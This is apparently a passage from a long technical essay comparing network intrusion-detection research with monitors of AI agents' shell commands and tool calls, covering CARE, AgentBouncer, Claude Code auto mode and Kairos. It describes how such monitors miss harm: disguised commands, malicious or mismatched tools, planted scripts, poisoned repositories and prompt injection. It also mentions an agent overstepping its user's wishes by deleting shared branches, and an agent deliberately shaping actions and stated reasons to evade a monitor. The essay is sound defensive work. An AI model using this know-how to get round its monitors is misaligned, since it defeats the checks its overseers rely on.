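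CARE allows a command with a total below 0.15 and blocks one at 0.35 or above. Commands in between get a closer look. Liu and colleagues give the example of a developer who copies a finished build to another machine. Network transfers score 0.40 for action, and the command matches a pattern for transfers between machines, which scores 0.75. The other two scores are zero, so the total is 0.3 × 0.40 + 0.3 × 0.75 = 0.345, just below the threshold for an automatic block.

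CARE blocks one of these middling commands if a single piece of evidence is strong enough by itself, such as any access to a file that holds passwords or keys. Otherwise it passes the command and the scores to a language model, which must answer "safe" or "dangerous" and is told to choose "dangerous" when unsure. In the example, the model allowed the copy.

CARE fails closed in one other case, when its parser can't interpret a command that contains a word from a list of high-risk terms. If the command contains none of those terms, it goes on to the remaining checks, so the design is only partly fail-closed. In a small test with 65 dangerous commands, the parser failed on 11% and CARE detected 89%. Liu and colleagues describe the failures as blocked commands, but the two figures add up to 100%, so it is unclear whether CARE stopped them.

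### How well did it work?

The main test used 220 dangerous commands and 329 safe ones, taken mostly from public collections. Liu and colleagues set CARE's thresholds on 1,313 other commands. They kept close variants of the same command in the same set, so that CARE wouldn't be tested on near-copies of commands they had used to tune it. They ran the same test on other checkers.

| Checker | Dangerous commands blocked | Safe commands blocked | Average time per command |
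|---|---|---|---|
| 22 simple text rules | 17.3% | 0% | 0.01 ms |
| A language model that judges every command | 67.3% | 11.2% | 46 ms |
| Granite Guardian, IBM's safety model | 82.3% | 45.9% | 17 ms |
| CARE without its language model | 75.9% | 1.8% | 0.3 ms |
| CARE | 75.9% | 0.9% | 2.3 ms |

CARE blocked fewer safe commands than any of the six checkers that relied entirely on a language model. Two of the six, Meta's Llama Guard 3 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-Safeguard, came close, blocking 1.2% and 1.8% of safe commands, but they blocked only about 40% and 30% of the dangerous ones. CARE used its own model on only 23 of the 549 commands, and the model allowed three safe commands that CARE would otherwise have blocked. CARE also had little effect on ordinary work, as an agent completed 57.0% of 300 harmless tasks with CARE and 57.3% without it.

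But CARE missed 53 of the 220 dangerous commands. Liu and colleagues calculate that if 100 out of 10,000 commands were dangerous, CARE would stop about 76 of them, miss 24 and block about 90 safe commands. They present it as a way to reduce risk alongside other protections, and it looks like a good one given how few safe commands it would block. It still misses far too many dangerous commands to guarantee that an agent follows a rule.

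A test of disguised commands used 50 dangerous ones, each disguised in five ways. CARE blocked 90.8% of the resulting 250, with its lowest rate, 84%, on escaped or encoded text. The model that judged every command blocked 98.4%, but it also blocked about a quarter of the safe commands in that test, compared with 11.6% for CARE. Some of those safe commands were included because they looked dangerous, which partly explains why CARE blocked a larger share of safe commands here than in the main test.

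These results are encouraging for CARE as a whole, but they don't show how much the rewriting contributes to its good performance on disguised commands. Liu and colleagues switched off each of the four scores in turn and measured the loss. They didn't do the same for the rewriting stage.

In another test, the extra language model made CARE less effective. Liu and colleagues gave a model harmful tasks, collected 600 of the commands it wrote and ran them in an isolated environment. With no checker, 449 ran successfully. CARE cut this to 224 without its language model but only to 315 with it, because the language model approved commands that the scores had flagged. They think this may be because the same model wrote and judged the commands. A second check that can only overturn blocks can rescue safe commands, but it is risky against an adversary because it can also let harmful ones through.

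### The shell still gets the original

The 2001 normalizer sends its corrected packets to the endpoint, whereas CARE checks a rewritten copy of the command and, if it passes the check, lets the original go to the shell. Rewriting can help CARE recognise commands it would otherwise overlook. However, CARE and the shell may still interpret a command differently because CARE's parser and the shell are separate programs.

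*ParseGap* (2026) tested eight production coding agents and found differences between what their checks approved and what actually ran.

A closer equivalent of the normalizer would pass the rewritten command to the shell. Any mistake in the rewriting would then change what the agent does, as with the payment on the wrong day, so the rewriting rules would have to be much more reliable than those a checker uses only for its own analysis. The designers could keep the rules manageable by accepting only a small part of the shell's language and refusing the rest.

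Even if rewriting ensures that the monitor and the shell read a command the same way, the monitor may still not know what the command will do. The text of `make test` is unambiguous, but its effect depends on the project's build file, which the agent may have just edited, and on which program called "make" the shell finds first. In the earlier notation, rewriting fixes the message x but not the unseen facts s, and the effect E(x,s) depends on both.

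With packets, many of the facts that a monitor lacked affected only how the endpoint reassembled the data, so a normalizer could make them irrelevant by leaving only one way to reassemble it. With a shell command, the facts that matter often determine its effect directly. Suppose an agent's cleanup script deletes whatever folder the variable BUILD_DIR names. The script removes temporary files if the variable holds `build/output`, but the same text removes the developer's photographs if somebody has set the variable to the folder that contains them.

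CARE partly addresses this by checking where paths and shortcuts lead. But a shortcut can point to one folder during the check and another when the command runs, and Liu and colleagues state that CARE doesn't replace protections against such changes. Because CARE judges each command separately, it also can't detect harm that builds up over several commands that each look acceptable.

A normalizer could solve the BUILD_DIR problem by replacing the variable with the folder's actual name, approving that version of the command and sending it to the shell. It would first have to find out what value the variable will have when the shell runs the script.

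## Can the monitor learn what the endpoint will do?

A monitor can often learn what the endpoint will do, either by testing it beforehand or by having it report its own state. For example, before approving a script that deletes whatever folder BUILD_DIR names, a monitor could query the shell for the variable's current value. Network researchers have tried the same approach with packets. The advantage is that the monitor doesn't alter the traffic, so it doesn't break tools such as traceroute or change what a sender meant.

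### Testing machines in advance

In 2003 Umesh Shankar and Vern Paxson presented Active Mapping, a system that sends test packets to each machine on a network and stores the results in a profile. The profile covers the machine's rules for handling ambiguous packets and its place in the network, which affects what packets reach it. When ambiguous traffic for that machine arrives, the monitor looks up the profile and applies the machine's rules.

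Aubard and colleagues used tests of this kind in their 2025 comparison of operating systems. They sent a machine two overlapping pieces of data with different contents, in a message whose contents the receiver is meant to send back. The reply showed which piece the machine had used where they overlapped. Two pieces can be arranged in 13 ways, nine of which involve an overlap, so nine tests cover every kind of overlap between two pieces.

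Shankar and Paxson tested about 6,700 machines and found that operating systems varied widely. They described five ways of reassembling overlapping fragments, according to *Analysis of Anomalies in the Internet Traffic Observed at the Campus Network* (2017), a study of traffic at a university's internet gateway.

They also reported that the profiles added very little overhead to the monitor. This is plausible, since looking up a stored rule takes much less work than holding and rewriting data, as a normalizer does. Most of the effort goes into building the profiles and keeping them correct.

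### Profiles go out of date

A profile describes a machine as it was on the day of the test. If 1% of 6,700 machines changed their behaviour or address each week, a map would be wrong for 67 of them a week later. In *Re: Preventing layer 3/4 evasions*, a message to an intrusion detection mailing list, Paxson (2007) called this turnover a significant difficulty. He leaned towards normalization, even though he had helped invent Active Mapping. Snort's developers had apparently chosen profiles instead.

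Keeping a profile of each machine is even harder on large networks. Several machines may share one public address, and a server may give the same address to a laptop in the morning and a phone in the afternoon. Snort looks up its profiles by address, so *Analysis of Anomalies in the Internet Traffic Observed at the Campus Network* judged a table of individual machines unmanageable on such networks. The researchers instead had Snort treat every destination as a Windows machine.

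The monitor's rules can also be out of date. Snort and Suricata come with reassembly rules, and the operator chooses one for each machine. Those rules are based on tests published in 2005 and 2007. Aubard and colleagues found that Windows and Linux have since changed how they reassemble IPv4 fragments, though their handling of TCP has barely changed. An operator can therefore correctly enter "Linux" for a machine and still give the monitor the wrong rule.

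A recent profile can also fail if it covers too few cases. In a further test with TCP, Aubard and colleagues found that Snort and Suricata matched the latest versions of Windows, Debian (a version of Linux) and OpenBSD on every overlap between two pieces. With three overlapping pieces, only Snort's Windows rule still matched in every case. The researchers call this check preliminary, but it shows that a rule that works for pairs doesn't always work for larger groups.

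A profile of how a machine reassembles packets doesn't cover how its applications behave, such as how its web server reads a backslash. *Network Intrusion Detection* points out that a complete database would have to model every variant of every operating system and application on the site, which could be an immense task.

A profile of an AI agent's shell would go out of date much faster. A machine's handling of packets changes when somebody updates it, perhaps a few times a year, but a shell's variables and working folder can change with every command, and the agent itself issues many of those commands. If a monitor looked up BUILD_DIR at the start of the session, it could have the wrong value a minute later. It needs to look up the value just before the script runs and make sure nothing changes it in between.

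### Following every possible reading

A monitor that can't find out which reading of a message is correct could follow all of them. In bifurcating analysis, the monitor splits its record of a connection in two whenever a message has two possible readings, and analyses each version separately from then on.

Handley and colleagues give an example where this works well. During a login over Telnet, an old protocol for typing commands on a remote machine, either the Backspace key or the Delete key erases the last letter, depending on the machine. Suppose someone types "roof", presses Backspace and types "t". If Backspace erases, the name is "root", the administrator's account. The monitor keeps one version in which Backspace erases and another in which Delete does. The same key erases throughout the login, so one of the two versions will be right however long the person types.

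Paxson called this approach "fundamentally limited". It breaks down when each new packet is ambiguous in a new way, because the number of versions the monitor must track then doubles with each packet and reaches about a trillion after forty. An attacker can send forty packets in a moment, and even harmless faulty traffic could overwhelm the monitor.

The number of versions needed depends on whether the unknown facts stay fixed. If a machine always follows one of five known rules for fragments, five versions are enough, no matter how many fragments arrive. But a router may drop any packet on the way, so each packet adds a new unknown. The five versions also help only if the list of rules is complete, and the results with three pieces suggest that completing it is difficult.

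Even when the list of possible readings is short, the monitor can approve a message only if the rule allows every one of them, as with the payment order. Some scripts have no short list, such as one that downloads a file and runs whatever commands it contains.

### What a port number is worth

To predict how an endpoint will read a message, a monitor must first identify the message's protocol. In the early 2000s, IDSs did this by port number, which is included in each packet and directs it to a particular program on the receiving machine. By convention, web servers use port 80 and mail servers use port 25, but people can run either on another port.

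*Dynamic Application-Layer Protocol Analysis for Network Intrusion Detection* (Dreger, Feldmann and colleagues, 2006) reported that port numbers could not classify about 40% of the packets at the University of California, Berkeley. Some of this traffic had an innocent cause, such as a student without administrator rights running a web server on a spare port. But attackers also often put file servers on unusual ports of machines they had broken into.

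The researchers extended Bro to identify a connection's protocol by its contents. The new version searches the start of each connection, normally the first four kilobytes, for patterns typical of a protocol. It requires a match in both directions so that an attacker who controls only one end can't easily trigger the wrong analysis. After a match, Bro starts a parser for that protocol and gives it the saved start of the connection. If the parser can't interpret the data, the match was probably a mistake.

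They ran this version on a 24-hour recording of 137 million connections, made in October 2005 at the edge of Munich's scientific network. They switched off identification by port number and looked for four protocols.

| Protocol | Connections confirmed on unexpected ports | Pattern matched, but the parser rejected it |
|---|---|---|
| HTTP (web) | 1,283,132 | 21,153 |
| FTP (file transfer) | 14,488 | 180 |
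| IRC (chat) | 1,421 | 91 |
| SMTP (mail) | 69 | 0 |

The second step was useful because patterns alone would have mislabelled 91 of 1,512 apparent chat connections, or about 6%. But reading the contents of every connection took more processor time, about 13.8% more than ordinary Bro used on a 29-minute part of the recording.

The researchers also ran the system on live traffic. In one day at Berkeley, it found 568 internal web servers on unexpected ports. At both Berkeley and Munich, it found file servers on compromised machines, although both sites already used Snort signatures meant to detect them. It also searched chat connections for signs of bots, programs that let an attacker control a hijacked machine remotely. At Munich, it found bots at more than 100 addresses, and the operators trusted the results enough to let it block those machines automatically.

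Port numbers were still a good guide for surveying ordinary traffic. In the Munich recording, a separate set of patterns recognised web traffic in nearly 99% of the successful connections to port 80. But port numbers are a poor guide for security because the attacker chooses the port and because, as Dreger and colleagues argued, the number of malicious connections on unexpected ports matters more than the share of harmless ones.

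Knowing the protocol doesn't establish what a connection is for, either. At Berkeley, the system attributed 28% of the web connections it found on unexpected ports to Gnutella, a file-sharing program that sent its own messages over the web's protocol. As with normalization, two cooperating endpoints can also defeat the method, for instance when a bot and its controller use a private dialect.

In general, a channel's label, such as the name of an agent's tool, doesn't establish what the channel carries. A tool called `run_tests` may only run tests, but its name is no evidence of that.

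### Getting reports from the endpoint

A host IDS doesn't have to predict how a machine will reassemble its packets, because it runs on that machine. Its records can also contain facts that never cross the network. For instance, Telnet has no message for a successful login, so a network monitor has to infer from the traffic whether the password worked, while a host IDS can get the result from the server itself.

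Handley and colleagues accepted that a host IDS removes the ambiguity but thought relying on it amounted to giving up on network detection. A few monitors on the main links can cover a whole site, whereas host IDSs need somebody to install and maintain software on every machine. Each host IDS also covers only its own machine. If an attacker tries one password on each of a thousand machines, each machine records a single failed login, which looks like a typing mistake until someone combines the records.

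A host's records don't always contain more evidence, either. Almgren and Lindqvist (2007) compared the evidence that attacks on web servers leave in network traffic, application records and host records. They concluded that some of these sources may contain no trace of certain attacks.

A compromise is to keep one central network monitor and have important applications report to it. Dreger, Kreibich and colleagues tried this with Bro and the Apache web server in *Enhancing the Accuracy of Network-based Intrusion Detection with Host-based Context* (2005). For each request, Apache sent Bro the original text, the web address as Apache had decoded it, the name of the file it served and the result code. Bro would have needed a copy of the server's settings and full folder layout to work out the file name itself.

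Bro searched the decoded address for signs of attack. This worked even for encrypted requests, because Apache had already decrypted them. For unencrypted requests, Bro also decoded the address from the packets and compared its result with Apache's. A difference could reveal an evasion attempt or a bug in either program.

The researchers ran the system for two weeks on two web servers at the Technical University of Munich, the busier of which handled 20,000 to 30,000 requests a day. Most of the differences came from requests that tried to use the server as a relay to other websites, and none mattered for security. This is encouraging, but both servers ran Apache, and the researchers worried that a wider variety of servers might produce many more harmless differences.

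Sending the reports took little time or bandwidth. A request for a simple page took about 2 milliseconds, and reporting it added about 0.3 milliseconds. Reports averaged 455 bytes, so a site with 2,000 requests a second would send less than a megabyte of reports a second. Reporting could even reduce total processing, because decoding web traffic from packets can multiply Bro's processor use by four to six.

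In another test, the researchers deliberately slowed Bro down. Apache kept serving pages at its usual speed because it stored at most 1,000 unsent reports and discarded the oldest once it reached that limit. The design therefore fails open, meaning that an overloaded monitor loses reports while the web server keeps running. Each report includes the result of the request, so it arrives too late to stop that request.

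The monitor also has to trust these reports, and an attacker who takes over the server can falsify them. If the traffic is unencrypted, Bro could use its own copy of the request to detect a false report of what arrived, but not a false report of what the server then did.

### Encryption

Most of these methods assume that the monitor can read the traffic. Encryption increasingly prevents that, especially TLS, the protocol that protects web connections. Moriarty and Morton (2018) surveyed the consequences in *Effects of Pervasive Encryption on Operators*, written for the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards. They trace part of the growth in encryption to Edward Snowden's disclosures about government surveillance, after which companies such as Google and Yahoo encrypted the traffic between their data centres.

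TLS leaves port numbers visible but hides the contents that Dreger and colleagues used to check them. Some other forms of encryption hide the port numbers too. A monitor can try to infer more from the size and timing of the traffic, but Moriarty and Morton warn that it becomes less accurate as it relies more on such guesses.

Monitoring software on the endpoint avoids the problem because it can read data before encryption. Moriarty and Morton note that some people doubt this can work across a large company, but that some large companies already do it effectively. Endpoint monitoring is harder when employees use their own phones and laptops, since the company may not have the right to monitor everything on them.

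Wider encryption weakens security monitoring less than it might seem, because it mostly hides ordinary traffic that monitors could once read. Attackers had strong encryption long before most websites used it, and investigators have developed ways to find malicious traffic inside encrypted connections.

### Decrypting traffic on the way

Many organisations respond by intercepting encrypted connections. An interception product sits between the browser and the website, decrypts and inspects what the browser sends, and forwards it over a second encrypted connection. The browser would normally reject this because it checks the website's certificate, a signed proof of identity. The administrator therefore installs the product's own certificate on each device so that the browser accepts the product in the website's place.

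In *The Security Impact of HTTPS Interception* (2017), Durumeric, Ma and colleagues measured how common interception was. Each browser opens encrypted connections in a characteristic way, so an opening that doesn't match the browser suggests another program made the connection. They examined 7.75 billion openings from 2015 and 2016 at three services: Firefox's update servers, a group of shopping sites, and Cloudflare, a company that delivers web pages for other sites. They then graded the encryption the browser could have used and the encryption the interception product used instead.

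| Service | Share of connections intercepted | Of those: less secure | More secure | Severely broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firefox updates | 4.0% | 65.7% | 0% | 36.8% |
| Shopping sites | 6.2% | 26.5% | 4.1% | 17.7% |
| Cloudflare (US) | 10.9% | 45.3% | 14.0% | 16.0% |

"Severely broken" means that an attacker between the product and the website could intercept and decrypt the connection. Interception sometimes improved security, mainly for people with old browsers, but it reduced security much more often. The Cloudflare figures are the least certain, because bots that pretend to be browsers can look like interception.

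The products that companies install on their networks did especially badly. Of the intercepted shopping-site connections that showed signs of passing through one of these products, 58.1% were severely broken. Durumeric and colleagues also tested twelve of the products with their default settings. Eleven weakened the connection, and five of those introduced severe flaws. The twelfth copied the browser's choice of encryption methods.

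These measurements are about ten years old, and manufacturers may have fixed many of the faults. Interception still has a weakness that better software can reduce but not remove. *HTTPS Interception Weakens TLS Security*, an alert from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, explains that when an organisation uses an interception product to read traffic, the browser can verify only its connection to that product. It has to rely on the product to check the second connection, from the product to the website.

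Sometimes this trade is unnecessary. When Durumeric and colleagues could identify what had intercepted a connection to the shopping sites, it was antivirus software 58% of the time. Antivirus software already runs on the user's machine, where it can inspect files and the browser's memory. The researchers urged its makers to reconsider whether to intercept connections at all.

An organisation that runs an AI agent on its own machines has the same advantage. Its harness can record a tool call, and often the resulting request, before they are encrypted. Tools that run on the model provider's servers are an exception.

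## What does a monitor of an agent's tool calls miss?

Many developers put their monitors in the harness because it has each tool call in plain text before the tool runs. A monitor there misses anything a tool does that doesn't appear in the call or the tool's output. Recent experiments suggest that the missed actions can be seriously harmful.

### What the monitor receives

A tool-call monitor works from the agent's trajectory, the record of its prompts, tool calls and tool outputs. Designs differ in how much of this record the monitor receives. *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?* (2026) describes a checker that receives the user's request, up to 20 earlier steps, the full arguments of the proposed call and the tool's declared interface, but not the model's reasoning. If the checker hits an error or times out, it blocks the call. The guardrails in *GuardianAgentBench*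 (2026) also receive the agent's current plan. They can pass a call, block it or return it with advice on correcting it.

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has an "auto mode" in which a classifier approves or blocks actions in place of the user. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the classifier receives the user's messages and the tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the tools' outputs. Anthropic removed the explanations so that the agent couldn't talk the classifier into a bad decision, and the outputs because they may contain hostile instructions. As a result, if the agent tries to cancel "job abc123", the classifier can't determine whether the agent found that job in a list or made up the name.

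All three monitors check a call before it runs, so they can't have its output.

### The announced action and the executed one

A tool call specifies an action, but the code that carries it out may be somewhere else. A monitor that reads only tool calls misses little when a command deletes one named file, but much more when the command is `make test`, which may start four hundred tests whose code appears nowhere in the trajectory.

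If the agent wrote a script earlier in the session, the script's text is in an earlier tool call. Anthropic instructs its classifier to judge what such a script would do, not just the command that starts it. But if the script was already on the machine, the monitor doesn't have its text unless somebody provides it. The same is true of most tests and of the outside software a project depends on.

With a third-party tool, the harness may have only a name, a description and a list of arguments. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, used a language model to compare the descriptions and code of 19,200 tools available to agents through MCP, and found inconsistencies in 9.93% of them. Most of these descriptions misstated the tool's main function, often by overstating it, so hidden effects were less common than that figure suggests. Some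 of the inconsistencies probably had innocent causes, such as outdated documentation. The paper illustrates the problem with a weather tool that also saves the city the user asked about, updates a profile of the user and reports the query to an analytics service.

Hidden effects can also be malicious. In 2025 someone impersonating the email company Postmark published postmark-mcp, a tool that let agents send email. Its first 15 versions worked as promised, and developers downloaded it about 1,500 times a week, according to Security Boulevard's *Malicious MCP Server Found Quietly Stealing Emails* (2025). The next version, Postmark explains, secretly copied emails to an outside server. An agent's request to send an email could look the same before and after the change, because the extra recipient was in the tool's code.

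In the earlier notation, x is the trajectory and s includes the tool's code. A benign tool and a malicious one can produce the same x, so a monitor that receives only x cannot distinguish them.

### A tool that checks a patch and deletes a file

For example, in *AgentBouncer*, Joos and Pradel (2026) gave a coding agent a tool called `validate_patch`, which checks whether a patch (a file of proposed changes to a program) is in the right format and fits the project. The tool did this correctly, but it also deleted a system file that stores passwords and administrator lists for groups of users. The call looked harmless, and the output contained only the expected result of the check.

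They tried several defences on this attack:

- AgentSpec, which compares tool calls with fixed rules, had no rule that matched the call. The file was gone, and AgentSpec had also refused seven harmless calls.
- Drift, which uses language models to plan the task and check that each call fits the plan, allowed the call. So did a version of Meta's safety classifier, Llama Guard, that reads only the initial prompt.
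- Another version of Llama Guard, which judges every tool call, refused 31 of 39 harmless calls. The agent never got as far as `validate_patch`, so the file survived, but the task failed.
- AgentSentinel, which watches events in the operating system, correctly flagged the deletion and killed the program responsible. By then the file no longer existed.
- AgentBouncer, Joos and Pradel's own system, refused only the deletion. The agent went on to solve its task.

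### How AgentBouncer decides

AgentBouncer has the operating system pause system calls that affect files, start programs, use the network or manage running programs until AgentBouncer allows or refuses them. When it refuses a call, the program gets an ordinary "permission denied" error and can often continue without that call. The harness then adds a note about the refusal to the tool's output, so the agent can take it into account.

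For each call that needs a judgement, a language model receives the user's task, the current tool call, the agent's stated reason for it and the operation the program is attempting, but not tool outputs. The model assesses how necessary and how safe the operation is. It must refuse any unsafe operation, even a necessary one, and the less necessary an operation seems, the surer the model must be that it is safe.

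The model is given the user's task, so its verdict on an operation can depend on that task. Suppose a program tries to add a line to `.bashrc`, a file of commands that run whenever the user opens a shell. If the user asked the agent to change the shell's settings, the edit is necessary. If the user asked the agent to update a project's documentation, AgentBouncer should refuse the edit.

A system call that opens a network connection contains the destination address but not the data the program will send. AgentBouncer therefore forces outgoing traffic through a proxy, which decrypts web requests so that the model can judge their destination and contents.

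Asking a model about every operation would be far too slow. An average task involved 28,167 decisions, and Joos and Pradel estimate that a model would have needed about 25 hours and $13 to make them all. AgentBouncer settled almost 97% of them with a fixed list of 60 permissions for routine operations, such as reading shared software libraries. It also reused verdicts within a task, which left about eight decisions for the model.

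Like Anderson's reference monitor, AgentBouncer checks operations before they happen. But it relies on a large language model, which nobody can fully analyse and test, so it doesn't meet Anderson's requirement that the checker be small enough to verify. Joos and Pradel accept that their system offers no formal guarantee.

### The 340 attacks

For the main experiment, they took 85 harmful goals, such as stealing data or damaging system files, and tried each by four routes:

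- An injected instruction in the task description told the agent to run a harmful command, which it presented as a setup step.
- A malicious tool did what it advertised and also carried out the attack.
- A harmful script was already on the machine, and an injected instruction described it as a compulsory check.
- A poisoned repository (the project's own collection of files) contained code that did harm when the agent ran the tests or loaded the project.

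They combined each of the resulting 340 attacks with an ordinary task from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems with hidden tests that check the solution. The agent ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded and the percentage of tasks the agent solved when there was no attack.

| Defence | Injected instruction | Malicious tool | Planted script | Poisoned repository | All attacks | Tasks solved |
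|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.7 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 99.4 | 71.5 |
| Llama Guard, prompt only | 50.6 | 100 | 87.1 | 98.8 | 84.1 | 75.3 |
| Drift | 34.1 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 83.5 | 67.1 |
| Llama Guard, every call | 0 | 12.9 | 15.3 | 17.6 | 11.5 | 1.2 |
| AgentSpec | 5.9 | 89.4 | 0 | 20.0 | 28.8 | 63.5 |
| AgentSentinel | 16.5 | 50.6 | 25.9 | 42.4 | 33.8 | 76.5 |
| AgentBouncer | 12.9 | 7.1 | 15.3 | 7.1 | 10.6 | 72.9 |

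AgentBouncer reduced successful attacks from 338 to 36. Drift stopped about two-thirds of the injected instructions, where the harmful command was readable, but none of the attacks by the other routes. When an instruction told the agent to run a planted script, Drift added that step to the plan.

Llama Guard almost matched AgentBouncer when it judged every call, but it did so by refusing about 72% of harmless calls. A monitor that can't tell harmless calls from harmful ones can either allow nearly everything, which is close to what Drift did, or block nearly everything, which is close to what this version of Llama Guard did. Similarly, AgentSpec got a perfect score on planted scripts because one of its rules refused any command that started Python, which also blocked a good deal of normal programming.

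AgentSentinel had access to what programs did but still missed a third of the attacks. In 24 cases, all of the harm occurred before it could kill the program, and in another 37, some of the harm did. It also lacked the contents of network requests, and it classified the connection to the attacker as safe in 32 of 100 network attacks, a mistake AgentBouncer made twice.

Drift's poor result contrasts with the attack success of only 1.4% to 3.3% that *DRIFT* (2025) reports on AgentDojo, a set of tests in which the harmful act is itself a tool call, such as a payment to the attacker. Joos and Pradel had to adapt Drift to an agent with an unrestricted shell, which may have weakened it. But no adaptation would have given a trajectory monitor access to the deletion inside `validate_patch`.

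Two other experiments support this explanation. *ActPlane* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested monitors on rules from real software projects, such as "run tests before committing". An agent produced 114 sessions that each broke a rule. When the forbidden action was a tool call, three tool-call monitors did about as well as the ActPlane system, which enforces rules inside the operating system. The three monitors almost always failed when the action happened inside another program that looked harmless from outside. *guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and U, 2026) combined a check in the harness with a check on traffic to outside tools. Together these covered every tool call in a fixed set of actions, but none of the eight other actions, which included writing files and connecting directly to the network.

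### What the protection cost

AgentBouncer barely affected the agent's ordinary work. When not under attack, the agent solved 72.9% of its tasks with AgentBouncer and 71.5% without it, a difference of about one task in 85. AgentBouncer blocked at least one operation in 3.4% of harmless tool calls, but only 0.25% of the calls failed as a result. Often the program didn't need the blocked operation. For instance, a command that lists files may print the owners' ID numbers if it can't look up their names.

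The average task took 108 seconds instead of 60, and running the models cost 38% more, or about a third of a cent. That delay would annoy someone waiting for each answer, but it matters less for an agent that works alone. AgentSentinel added 4.5 times as much time and 9.6 times as much cost.

### The attacks that still succeeded

Most of the 36 successful attacks were steps that aren't clearly harmful by themselves, such as reading a possibly sensitive file and doing nothing further with it. The model approved these more often when the task description contained an excuse for them. Attacks that altered the description succeeded 14.1% of the time, compared with 7.1% for the others.

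In five cases the attack wrote malicious code into `.bashrc`. The model received the file's name and the program's request to write to it, but not the text to be written. Two more attacks succeeded because AgentBouncer reused an earlier approval too broadly. In one, the model had allowed a program to read a file about the computer's processor and extended that permission to the whole system folder, which also contained the attack's target.

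These attacks mostly got through because of the semantic gap. AgentBouncer could intercept the operations, but it had too little information to refuse them, or they didn't look suspicious enough. Making it stricter would not be a good solution. When Joos and Pradel removed its language model and refused everything outside the fixed list, no attack succeeded, but the agent solved only 8.2% of its tasks.

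The experiment tested only harm planted by outsiders. The agent was trying to do its job, and it ran harmful code because someone had misled it or hidden the code from it. Joos and Pradel assume that the agent and its model can make mistakes and be tricked but are not malicious. The 10.6% therefore doesn't estimate how often an agent would succeed if it deliberately tried to evade its monitor. Such an agent could choose its actions with the monitor in mind, and it would also write the stated reasons that AgentBouncer's model reads. The finding about tool-call monitors is more general, because an effect can be missing from the trajectory no matter who caused it.

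### What tool calls are good for

Many harmful actions are obvious from the tool call, especially when the monitor can compare it with the user's request. Anthropic describes a user who asked an agent to "clean up old branches", meaning old lines of work in a software project. The agent started deleting branches from the shared server, although the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. A monitor that receives both the request and the call can detect the mismatch. A network monitor would probably detect only an encrypted connection to a server that the agent uses all day.

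A tool-call monitor can also stop an action before it starts, often with little computation. Claude Code's auto mode uses a classifier to check actions, but skips it for tools that can't change anything and for edits inside the project. The classifier makes a quick yes-or-no decision on every other action and reasons at length only about the ones it flags. In a test on 10,000 real tool calls from Anthropic employees, it blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones.

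The classifier missed 17% of a small sample of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to the action. Better information about system calls wouldn't have corrected this mistake, because it was about what the user had authorised.

Tool-call monitors can cost more to run, though. In Joos and Pradel's experiment, Drift and the version of Llama Guard that judged every call both cost more than AgentBouncer. Each used a model more than 35 times per task, compared with about eight times for AgentBouncer.

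People can also read tool calls. AgentBouncer made 28,000 decisions per task for an agent limited to 40 rounds of tool calls. A person investigating an incident could read 40 rounds in an afternoon, but would need software to interpret the system calls.

People who can read a call may still not read it carefully. For Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), a research company hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and replaced one of their permission requests with a clearly dangerous command. 13.6% of the testers refused it, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Among testers who had already answered 50 or more requests, about 5% refused. The testers weren't working on their own projects, which may have made them less careful, but Claude Code's ordinary users approve 97% of requests. The danger in this study was visible in the command's text,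 so the 89% isn't evidence that auto mode would catch harm from tools like `validate_patch`.

Monitors that read a model's written reasoning may help reveal its goals and reasons for acting, as Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) suggest. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) found them substantially more effective than monitors of actions and outputs alone in almost every setting it studied. This advantage may not last, since OpenAI reports that its GPT-6 Astra is less monitorable than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Reasoning also can't establish what a tool did. An agent that calls `validate_patch` in good faith isn't thinking about deleting anything, so even a complete and honest record of its reasoning would not mention the missing file.

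## What does a monitor at the system boundary gain and lose?

The deletion inside `validate_patch` didn't appear in any tool call, but it still had to go through the operating system. A monitor at the system boundary works at that level. The boundary separates the environment where an agent and its tools run from everything outside it that they can affect. Actions cross it in only a few forms, such as file writes and network requests. A shell command, a third-party tool and a script the agent just wrote all look the same there if they write the same text to the same file.

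A monitor at the system boundary mainly gains coverage. Toyoda and colleagues listed 15 routes by which an agent's decision can turn into an action, and worked out which routes a monitor could check from each position. A monitor in the kernel, the core of the operating system, could check 13 of them in every case and one more in some set-ups. The only route it could not check at all was a tool that works purely in the harness's memory and affects nothing outside it. Five routes, including processes that keep running after a tool call returns, could not be checked from any other position they considered.

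These numbers describe what a monitor at this position could check, and a real monitor may check less. Zheng and colleagues built ActPlane, which compiles written rules into programs that run in the kernel and apply to every process the agent starts. When Toyoda and colleagues tested ActPlane on 15 actions, it checked seven of them. It missed all seven tool calls because it didn't intercept the operations that carried them.

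A monitor at the boundary can also inspect an effect before it is final. If an agent works on a copy of the user's files, the monitor can check what a command did to the copy before deciding whether to apply the changes to the originals. With the BUILD_DIR cleanup script, the monitor doesn't have to determine the variable's value in advance. It can let the script run on the copy, detect that the photographs are gone, and discard the copy.

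Two systems from autumn 2026, Kairos and Tether, use this idea in different ways.

### Kairos: a virtual machine with a guarded edge

Kairos, which Hempel, Loose and colleagues (2026) describe in *KAIROS*, runs an agent and its tools inside a small virtual machine, a simulated computer that runs on a real one. The agent needs no modification, so Kairos can also monitor agents whose code is secret. The monitor runs on the real computer, where the agent can't reach it. Three channels connect the virtual machine to the outside:

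- The file channel leads to the project's working folder.
- The network channel carries all internet traffic through a proxy that decrypts it.
- The control channel is the terminal where the user enters the task and receives the answer.

Kairos doesn't monitor the virtual machine's own system files. If `validate_patch` deleted one of those, the user would lose only the virtual machine's copy.

Kairos describes everything that crosses the boundary as an event with five parts:

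e = (channel, direction, operation, object, content)

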